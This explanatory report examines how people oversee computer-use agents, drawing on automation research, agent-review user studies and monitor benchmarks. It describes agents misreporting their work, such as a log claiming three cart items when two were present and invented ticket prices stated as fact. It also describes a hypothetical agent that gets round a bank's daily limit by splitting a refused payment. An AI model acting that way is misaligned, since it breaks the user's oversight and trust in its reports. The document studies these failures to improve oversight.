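People with weak awareness of what a system is doing take longer to detect its errors, because a wrong result looks odd only to someone who has an idea of the right one. Kaber and Endsley report that people who oversee a system often respond to malfunctions more slowly than people who actively control it. Once they notice a malfunction, they may not know which correction will help, and they may have lost the manual skill to make it. Before correcting the error, the bookkeeper would have to establish what the agent paid, from which account, and whether it changed anything else.

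Kaber and Endsley give two flights from the 1980s as examples. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, an engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't know anything was wrong until the autopilot failed too. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In Detroit, the crew of an MD-80 relied on a warning system that didn't work and took off without the right wing settings. All but one person on board died.

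A computer-use agent can hide a problem by compensating for it, as the 747's autopilot did. If the bank refuses a payment of $1,840 and the agent splits it in two, the bookkeeper gets the same message as on any other day. She can also make the same mistake as the Detroit crew and assume from the lack of a warning that the agent found nothing unusual.

Watching the agent would keep a user better informed than leaving the room. But Kaber and Endsley consider people poorly suited to monitoring, partly because people monitoring a system have less to do than those operating it and often have too many indicators to watch. Someone running five agents would be in much the same position.

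### Experiments in which the automation fails

Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning and asking the participants what was going on. Kaber and Endsley used this method with 30 students, who had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before they reached its centre. In some trials the simulation froze three times, and the students answered questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what would happen next. In other trials the automation failed three times, and the students worked by hand for a minute.

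The students let the most boxes reach the centre when they had no help. They dealt with the most boxes when they chose the targets themselves and the computer helped to remove them, and with fewer when the computer also helped to devise a strategy. In this task, at least, people gained more from help with carrying out a plan than with making one.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The amount of control they kept varied by condition. The system then failed, and participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions afterward. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

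The participants had no other task, and their workload did not differ measurably between conditions, so distraction by other work can't explain why they lost track. This suggests that a bookkeeper who watches one computer-use agent, with nothing else to do, may still understand the payment less well than if she had made it herself.

Later researchers called the general pattern the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation is supposed to improve performance when the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and Huiyang Li. It pooled 18 experiments, including the one by Endsley and Kiris, that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

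The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it moves in no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
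| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit during normal work is the clearest of these results. The evidence on awareness is more mixed than the average suggests, since awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four, and rose in two, including the one in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. The drop in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

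The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also recommended or took an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal work and −0.90 after a failure. This may be because people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first, and that understanding helps them when they have to take over.

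The −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a failure, and both came from the same research group. One was Manzey's life-support simulation, in which students also followed wrong diagnoses. The researchers found the pattern after searching through several factors that might explain differences between the experiments, so the pattern is better treated as a promising idea than as an established boundary.

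If the idea is right, approval prompts may offer less protection than they seem to, because the agent has already chosen the action by the time it asks for approval. The bookkeeper has then lost the benefit of choosing.

The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the advice, common since the 1990s, to use a middle level of automation. It found no level at which people got the benefits without any of the drawbacks. The correlations can't show whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, because they capture the direction of an effect and not its size. Suppose an agent saves five minutes on each of 1,000 invoices, or about 83 hours in total, and gets ten wrong. If being out of the loop adds two hours to each correction, the firm loses 20 hours, far less than the agent saved. If it adds ten hours to each, the firm loses 100 hours and would have done better without the agent.

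### Control rooms without the trade-off

Most participants in those experiments were students who had just learned a simple task. The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from experiments with people who run nuclear power plants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list a series of control-room experiments on automation that began in 1997, and describe their experience of this research as a road to disillusionment.

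In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) directly compare their results with the lumberjack effect. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator. A computerised system guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and either left the work to them or did it at one of three higher degrees of automation. The researchers analysed a failure in which a valve did not close.

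More automation did not measurably change the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. It raised their situation awareness, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a drop. In an earlier summary of what appears to be the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for this increase. That is a large effect: the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness scores that other known factors did not explain.

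Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect properly. Their best objection is that the failure was a broken valve in the plant, while the automation that helped the crews kept working. More automation might well make a broken valve easier to deal with, as long as the automation itself works correctly. To test the effect, the automation would have had to stop or given the crew a wrong instruction.

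That objection largely reconciles the two sets of results. More automation may help people cope with a faulty plant, but people who have come to depend on automation may cope worse when the automation itself is faulty.

Wickens and colleagues also suspected that the measure of awareness partly captured general knowledge of the plant. Operators judged how important various readings were, but didn't report what the readings were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the result. The same crews worked under different degrees of automation, so if the scores had reflected only general knowledge, they should have stayed about the same. The automation probably helped the crews see what was important, though nobody knows whether they also kept track of the current values.

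Two limitations of the experiment weaken its finding of no harm. It had eight crews for each order of conditions, which may be too few to reveal a real difference in how they handled the failure. It also did not measure performance during normal work, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal work and performance during failures.

The operators' ratings fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did, because they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't suffered, while Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more. Both positions are reasonable, since people can feel cut off from a process and still manage it well.

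Expertise may account for part of the disagreement too. A licensed operator who has lost track can work out what is going on from the instruments because she knows how the plant behaves, while a student who learned the task that afternoon has much less knowledge to draw on. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that experts were less affected, but so few of its experiments used experts that it could easily have missed a difference. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect holds in complex real workplaces.

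For computer-use agents, the kind of failure matters more than the choice between the two camps. If the bank's website is down, the agent is like the helper in the control room. A capable agent may find out when the site will be back and reschedule the payment. If the agent misreads the invoice, the automation itself has failed, as in the lumberjack experiments.

Even those experiments match an agent's mistakes only partly. When they measured performance after a failure, the automation had usually broken down completely and the participants had to take over. An agent that has misread $1,840 as $1,480 still reports that it has paid the invoice, so the bookkeeper has no reason to take over. The experiments therefore show more about how well she would recover from the error than about whether she would notice it. The flight-task and life-support experiments provide closer evidence on noticing,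 since people in them failed to catch wrong advice with the correct readings in front of them.

### When the work can wait

In a car or an aircraft, much of the danger comes from having little time to react. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who takes over from a highly automated car needs about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilize it fully. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 400 metres in 15 seconds. The bookkeeper, by contrast, could take 15 minutes to work out what her agent did, and usually nothing would get worse in the meantime.

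A user can undo much of an agent's office work. If the agent renames the wrong files, drafts a bad letter or moves a meeting to the wrong day, she can fix the mistake with little trouble, provided she finds out soon enough. For these tasks, slow and clumsy recovery, the last step of the out-of-the-loop process, is much less serious than it is for a pilot in flight.

An agent's mistakes may be harder to detect, though. A stall is obvious to everyone on board an aircraft, but a payment to the wrong supplier looks like any other line on a bank statement. By the time Alder Print sends a reminder, the accountant may have closed the month with the wrong total, or a manager may have put off another purchase because the account looked low.

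How easily someone can undo an action also depends on how soon she notices it, and so partly on how often she checks. The bookkeeper can easily stop an email that is still waiting to go out, but once the customer has read it, she can only apologise. A bank may be able to recall a transfer on the day it was made but not a week later.

Suppose an agent pays 20 invoices a day and gets one in 100 wrong. If a bookkeeper reviews its work every evening, she has 20 payments to check, and on most days none of them is wrong. If she reviews it once a month, she has to find about four errors among about 400 payments, and some of those errors will be weeks old. The agent makes the same mistakes either way, but with monthly reviews she has a longer search and fewer ways to fix what she finds.

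Office work also leaves records, so she can reconstruct what happened from the emails, the bank's confirmation and the agent's trace. Pilots in a sudden emergency may not have time to review records. In principle, she could be out of the loop all morning and catch up in the afternoon.

At five seconds per action, it would take more than 26 minutes to read a trace of 318 actions, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*. That is longer than it takes to pay an invoice by hand. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can make overall performance worse if it only turns an operator's work into other, more diffuse forms. For example, a bookkeeper might save ten minutes of typing but spend half an hour reviewing screenshots.

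### Three studies of later review

The most direct evidence on how well people check a computer-use agent comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft interface that lets users edit the agent's plans and refuse approval. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were used to working with agents.

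The first study gave participants three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser, chat with the agent and try again, so a wrong final result meant that both the person and the agent had failed.

- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order:** one of nine completed attempts was wrong. The agent's log said that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.
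- **Listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site:** five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the section with the recipes.
- **Comparing annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium:** ten of 12 attempts were wrong.

The aquarium task shows how a small assumption can make a result wrong. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it usually estimated one. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed, none of whom found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

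Participants didn't always act on their doubts. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Some errors were a matter of opinion. Another participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough.

Eight of the 12 participants said they would want to leave an agent running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. They found it tiresome to come back to because the trace was long and repetitive. One said that if they didn't check right away, "it's hard for me to go back."

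With so few people, these error rates are rough. Ten wrong results out of 12 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly all, and one out of nine could reflect anything from almost none to nearly half. The researchers also designed the tasks to cause some errors, and current agents would probably get more of the tasks right. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of error people overlook, such as an estimate presented as fact, an unstated assumption or a page the agent didn't finish reading.

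In the second study, participants returned to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The researchers tried three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was also always available.

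| Display | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 minutes |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. If these judgments are treated as independent, the gap between the flowchart and the specification could be anywhere from zero to about 54 percentage points. Each display also had its own set of tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the specification may have had easier tasks. The specification also took the most time, which could explain some of its advantage.

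Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. It had visited a sensible website, followed logical steps and shown evidence for its conclusion. A flowchart makes it easy to reason this way, because the sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each one correctly. For example, "Search the mailbox, open the invoice, read the total, pay" would look the same if the agent paid $1,480 instead of $1,840.

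But participants also struggled when the display left out the agent's process. Several found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other displays. They seemed to need an overview of the work and an easy way to reach the details behind it.

The third study tested an interface designed to provide both. The interface kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. Green ticks marked the requirements the agent had met, and other symbols marked unknown or contradicted ones. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

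Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65), though the confidence interval for this difference also included zero.

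The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface, so the new interface did not help them find more errors, which is what a bookkeeper would want from it. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

Participants who missed an error were also more confident in their wrong judgment with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excluded no effect. If the increase is real, it could do harm outside the study, because people who feel sure about a payment are less likely to phone the supplier to check it.

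The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. The bookkeeper might likewise confirm that the agent added up three invoices correctly but miss that one was from last year.

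All three studies are too small to show which display is best or to rule out a useful improvement from the final interface. The participants knew more about agents than most people do, and their task was to find errors. Some said they would put in less effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake. Outside a study, the catch rate could well be below 54%.

### Reports linked to evidence

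A chronological trace makes the user work out which of several hundred actions mattered. A short report could instead list the agent's important decisions and link each one to the evidence for it. The bookkeeper would read that the agent found two invoices from Alder Print and treated the later one as a correction, with a link to both, rather than that the agent clicked on an email and scrolled down.

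The third Magentic-UI study used a report of this kind as its interface, with links that people prepared by hand. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for organising the evidence automatically. The method first divides the record of a task into small pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result, and links each piece to its source. It then groups the pieces into activities, each made up of the user's request, the agent's actions and its answer. Both steps use fixed rules rather than a language model, so they can't invent evidence. A separate model, the monitor, then reads the organised record and lists the decisions that the user should verify.

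Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on software projects. In one set of tests, they changed a program's behavior in ways that its existing checks didn't detect, for example by replacing a strict comparison of answers with a looser one. The monitor had to find the changes by comparing the program with its documentation. In another set, they used records of 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision. The monitor had to identify that decision and the evidence for it.

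On the real sessions, seven of the eight models scored higher on all three of the study's measures when they read the organised evidence instead of the original record. Claude Sonnet 5 made one of the larger gains, from 0.38 to 0.48 on one measure and from 0.48 to 0.60 on another. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored slightly lower on two of the three measures. Even with the organised evidence, no model scored above 0.61 on any measure, so monitors still overlooked many of the decisions that users cared about.

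These are scores for models, and a better score for a monitor doesn't guarantee that a person will catch more errors. In the Magentic-UI study, people who were shown carefully selected evidence missed just as many wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also tried their method in five real research tasks, which illustrate how a user could act on the findings but don't measure how many errors users catch. All of their benchmark tests involved software, where a monitor can compare a program with a detailed written specification, while an instruction like "Pay the March invoice" gives a monitor much less to check against.

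Such a report could still save the bookkeeper a lot of reading. If a monitor picks out three decisions from 300 actions, she can spend a minute on each and finish long before she could have read the whole trace. But she would have to trust the monitor's selection, and she would be less likely to find a decision it left out, because she would no longer be looking through the rest.

The source of the evidence also matters. In the pizza task, the agent's log listed three items but the cart held two, so a user could have caught the error from a link to the cart but not from a link to the log. For a payment, the report should show the bank's confirmation next to the invoice so that the user can compare them without relying on the agent's description.

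Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted reports to cover what the agent hadn't done. One preferred the specification because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find. Another could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the search had been complete. A report can't link to an email the agent never opened, but it can state that the agent searched for "Alder Print March", opened the first of four results and assumed there was only one invoice. The bookkeeper would then know about the other three emails and could open them in less than a minute.

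## Changing the level of autonomy during a task

The bookkeeper can change modes partway through an invoice. She could let the agent search her mailbox alone, require her approval for the payment, and take over the browser if the bank's site malfunctions. Under adaptable automation, the person changes the level during the task. Under adaptive automation, the system changes it, as Claude Code does when it returns to manual approval after several blocked actions. Some writers use "adaptive" for both kinds, as in *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US nuclear regulator.

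A switch can also affect only part of a task, or change how the person does it. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives the example of a pilot who changes from hand controls to spoken commands.

### What can trigger a switch

- **A critical event:** the agent reaches a payment page, or the bank refuses a transfer. Software can detect such events easily, but only if a designer has thought of them in advance.
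- **Measured performance:** the system changes the level when results cross a threshold. In the classic experiments these were the operator's results, but software can also count an agent's failed actions. In either case, something has to go wrong first.
- **Signs of workload:** researchers have used heart activity, eye movements, brain activity and the number of targets on a screen. These could give a warning before performance drops, but bodily signals change quickly, and talking or moving can disturb them.
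- **The model's own uncertainty:** the agent asks because it can't tell which of two invoices to pay. This needs no sensors, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong.
- **The person's choice:** the bookkeeper presses a button. She may know something the software doesn't, but she has to be paying attention.

### Short returns to manual work

Some researchers hoped that switching levels would keep people alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people do three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed. Every group caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

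In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The comparison groups left the task automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, people could still have missed many failures. For example, someone who had caught 30% before would have caught about 50% afterwards.

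A later experiment, reported in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), did not find the lasting benefit. It tested 54 students over four 25-minute sessions, and half of them repeatedly took over for five minutes. These students detected more malfunctions while they worked by hand, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the effect may be less dependable than the 1996 result suggests. With only nine students in each combination of conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

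Kaber and Endsley (2004) examined the level of automation and switching together in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students tracked and eliminated moving targets while also doing a monitoring task. The level of automation was low, intermediate or high, and control switched between student and computer on a fixed timetable. The level had the most effect on the main task, with the best performance at low levels and the best situation awareness at intermediate ones. The switching mainly affected workload and the monitoring task. Since the switches didn't depend on how busy the students were, this experiment can't show what well-timed switches would do.

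*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009) tested automation that switched on in response to the operator's performance. Students supervised simulated drones and ground vehicles and had to notice when a target moved on a map. O'Hara and Higgins report that the students noticed more of these moves, with less workload, when automated help came on only after their performance dropped than when it was always on. Their situation awareness was about the same either way.

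### What switching costs

Changing the level of autonomy during a task can disrupt the work, even when the change is meant to help. In a 2007 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, students played Tetris with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Both turning the aid on and turning it off disrupted their play. The changes followed a timetable, so some probably came at bad moments.

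Research on complex automation has also found that operators often don't know that the mode has changed, and that systems with many modes cause more errors. If the bookkeeper thinks her agent will ask before paying, but it has gone back to acting alone, she may leave it a doubtful invoice, which it may then pay. The opposite mistake is safer but wastes time, since she may assume the agent is working when it has spent the afternoon waiting for her approval.

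Frequent switches make a system hard to predict. If performance hovers around a threshold, the level may change every few seconds. One remedy is to wait briefly before switching to see whether the change in performance lasts. Another is to switch back only when performance is well above the threshold that triggered the first switch.

Explanations meant to reduce confusion about each switch can add to the user's workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four sessions of a multitasking test, with automation driven by a model of their workload. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased workload, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. A short label such as "Waiting for you" may therefore be more useful to a busy person than a full explanation.

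### Who should control the switch

The main argument for letting the system decide is that people need help most when they are too busy to ask for it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In one, half the 40 students wore sensors that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic according to their brain activity. In the other, half the students pressed a button to automate the task for ten seconds. Each experiment's comparison group got the same switches at the same times but had no control over them.

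Students with the button reported more workload than both their comparison group and the students with the brain-based system. They also did worse than their comparison group on a separate resource-management task. Apart from workload, the button and brain-based groups didn't differ significantly, and students with the brain-based system didn't perform better than their own comparison group. The experiments are therefore better evidence that operating a switch is a burden than that a machine chooses better moments to switch.

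Other experiments favour letting the person decide when to change the level. In a 2012 study that O'Hara and Higgins summarise, students supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they ordered the changes themselves than when their performance triggered the changes, though their workload was higher. Vogl and colleagues found that aviators understood the situation much better across voluntary handovers than forced ones (η² = 0.58, a large effect), and relied on the automation more appropriately.

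In an emergency, the machine may have to act against the person's wishes. Itoh and Inagaki tested a driving aid that could warn drivers, stiffen the steering wheel or take over the steering to avoid a collision. Taking over worked best, but drivers liked it least.

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a hybrid scheme for controlling a simulated robot arm, in which the system switches the level of autonomy by default and the operator can override it. This scheme generally led to better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, and participants preferred it. When asked to choose between switches triggered by the system and switches they triggered themselves, participants preferred their own, partly because unexpected switches had sometimes confused them.

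Much of the case for automatic switching depends on time pressure, which the bookkeeper rarely faces. She can usually let a payment wait while she finds the right button. Wrongly raising the agent's autonomy can also do her more harm than wrongly lowering it. If the software needlessly asks for approval, she loses a minute, but if it wrongly stops asking, she may lose $1,840. A sensible arrangement would let either the software or the bookkeeper reduce the agent's autonomy, but only the bookkeeper increase it. The experiments above didn't test this arrangement, so the argument for it rests on these unequal losses.

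### Delegating by named plans

A single switch for autonomy gives only crude control over a job with many parts. Miller proposed that people delegate work through named plans, or "plays", and he and Parasuraman developed the idea in a 2007 paper. Both the person and the machine recognize a play's name, and each play breaks down into smaller named tasks.

In Miller's drone example, the whole mission is a play called "Overfly target", and the flight within it is a series of waypoints. An operator can call the whole play and let the software plan everything, call only the flight, or give each waypoint herself. She can also add conditions that the software's plan has to meet. She changes the level of automation by choosing how much of the job to delegate, so she doesn't have to remember what a label like "mode 3" means.

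The bookkeeper could have a play called "Pay supplier invoice", which searches for the invoice, looks for corrections, compares account numbers, fills in the form and submits it. On an ordinary day she might call the whole play and require approval only for the last step. If Alder Print's email looked odd, she could call just "Find the invoice and any corrections" and do the rest by hand.

Someone has to write the plays, though, and the plays may not fit a case the writer didn't expect. In a 2010 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, students controlled three simulated drones by hand only, with scripts also available for tasks such as targeting, or with both scripts and full automation available. They did better with more options, but dealt no better with an event the automation couldn't handle. The students with more options also had more automation, so the flexibility itself may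 not have caused the improvement.

### Predicting when web users will step in

Agents could switch between levels of autonomy more smoothly if they could predict when their users wanted to be involved. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 20 web tasks with a browser agent that they could pause or override. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest.

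People stepped in to correct errors, to help with awkward pages and to impose preferences they hadn't stated. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and mention the brand only after watching the agent pick another one. Some users hardly ever intervened, some took over late and kept control, and others alternated with the agent or made short corrections and handed the task back.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether models could predict the exact steps at which people would intervene, leaving out users who hardly ever intervened. The test had 251 steps, and the published scores imply the following counts.

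| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Ask at every step | 37 | 214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on users' behaviour | 8 | 8 |

The trained model seldom interrupted without reason, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as it would have been if the model never asked. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because a prompt one step early counts as both a miss and a false alarm, though the user might find it just as helpful. The general-purpose models are also old, and newer ones may predict better.

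Guo and colleagues also built a trained model into a working agent, which asked the user only when the model predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 had never used that version, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. The ratings covered effort, control and perceived speed, but not how many of the agent's errors people caught.

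Predicting more accurately when people step in wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer, because people don't always step in when they should. In the Magentic-UI aquarium task, half of the users whose agent made up a child's ticket price didn't notice. A model trained on their behaviour would learn to carry on at that point.

Preferences are a more promising reason to pause, because the user knows the answer and the agent doesn't. The toothpaste example suggests asking when the choice comes up, since people may not think of a preference before they see the options. An agent that finds two March invoices could show the bookkeeper both and ask which to pay. Guo and colleagues didn't test pauses for preferences separately, so it isn't known how often such questions would help or annoy users.

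### Getting a busy user's attention

Even a well-chosen pause fails if the user doesn't notice it. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of keeping people informed about an agent's work while they do something else. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems in eight-minute sessions while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to put two errors in each column.

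Sidekick shows a small window with a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour. A second model compares the screen before and after each action to check whether the action worked. The window turns yellow after more than three consecutive errors, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. When it turns red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick gives her a spoken or written summary and a replay of what happened.

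| Arrangement | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Spreadsheet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 115 | – | – |
| Agent with ordinary chat | 148 | 79 | 2.5 |
| Agent with chat and a small text window | 139 | 69 | 2.3 |
| Agent with Sidekick | 162 | 98 | 1.3 |

Sidekick's lead over ordinary chat in total score could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but its advantages on the spreadsheet were statistically significant. Participants didn't do worse at arithmetic. They didn't check on the agent measurably more often or for longer, but they seem to have used their checks better. The small text window didn't help, and one participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

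The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it can't show how much the colours, the replay or the automatic pause each contributed. Participants also had an unusually strong reason to look for errors, since they lost 12 points for each wrong entry and gained three for each correct one. In pilot tests with smaller penalties, people had overlooked errors. Bookkeepers who aren't being scored may pay less attention to a yellow window.

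### A rule for the invoice

Suppose the bookkeeper lets her agent pay suppliers without asking, but it must switch to confirm-before-act mode if an invoice's account number differs from the one saved at the bank or if three of its actions fail in a row. It stays in that mode until she hands control back, so it can't switch back and forth on its own.

The rule works well against a forged email with new bank details. The software finds that the account numbers don't match, so the agent stops before submitting the payment. The prompt shows both numbers to the bookkeeper, who phones Alder Print.

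It works badly if the account number is right but the bank has a daily limit of $1,500. The agent submits $1,840 twice, and the bank refuses both times. The agent then tries $920, which the bank accepts, so the count of failures returns to zero. The agent submits the other $920 three times and switches modes only after the third refusal. The bookkeeper might have preferred to use the firm's second account or ask the bank to raise the limit, but the agent has already paid half of the invoice.

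Counting all failures instead of consecutive ones wouldn't have helped, because the third failure would still have come after the first $920 payment. Switching after two failures would have stopped that payment, but it would also interrupt her whenever the agent missed a button twice. A better trigger is a mismatch between the amount on the form and the invoice total, checked before every submission. This would stop the agent before it paid the $920, though it would prompt her unnecessarily whenever she had arranged to pay in instalments.

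However, the comparison works only if the total is correct. If the agent misreads $1,840 as $1,480 and the software uses the agent's figure, the two amounts match. The payment is also under the bank's limit, so both checks pass and the agent never switches.

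## Skill loss under each mode

If the agent misreads an invoice total and software checks the payment against that misread total, only someone who looks at the invoice can catch the mistake. The bookkeeper can catch it today because she has handled thousands of invoices. She may gradually lose that ability if an agent takes over the work.

"Deskilling" can mean three things here. The first is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. After a year of delegating, the bookkeeper reconciles a supplier's account less well than she used to. The second is failure to acquire the skill. A trainee who has always had the agent may never learn to reconcile an account. The third is loss of current knowledge of a particular system, which can happen even to an expert who keeps her skill. She may not know, for example, that Alder Print changed banks in May, because the agent dealt with it.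 This resembles the loss of situation awareness during a single task, but it builds up over weeks. A one-minute briefing would bring her up to date, whereas the trainee may need months of teaching.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation undermines the people who back it up comes from a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the operators of automated industrial plants. Her argument has five premises:

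1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill at the controls, and diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves.
3. Both fade without use. Physical skills lose their fine timing, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it.
4. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
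5. When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the work demands more skill than usual.

Automation removes the practice people need for the tasks it still leaves to them. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge didn't think monitoring alone was any easier. A company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. An unskilled operator could call a supervisor, but the supervisor may be out of practice too.

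Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have those skills, and she doubted that classroom teaching could supply them without practice. Her argument covers all three kinds of loss.

The bookkeeper can usually spend half an hour catching up before she acts, so the fourth premise matters less in an office than in a power station. The third premise matters more, because extra time doesn't help someone who no longer knows what to look for. Later research on pilots suggests that some skills fade much faster than others.

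### Hand-flying and thinking

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers took away different aids and graded how well the pilots managed without them.

The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. With both off, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities during the arrival phase. They missed seven of 48 speed targets, compared with four when the autopilot flew, a difference that could be due to chance.

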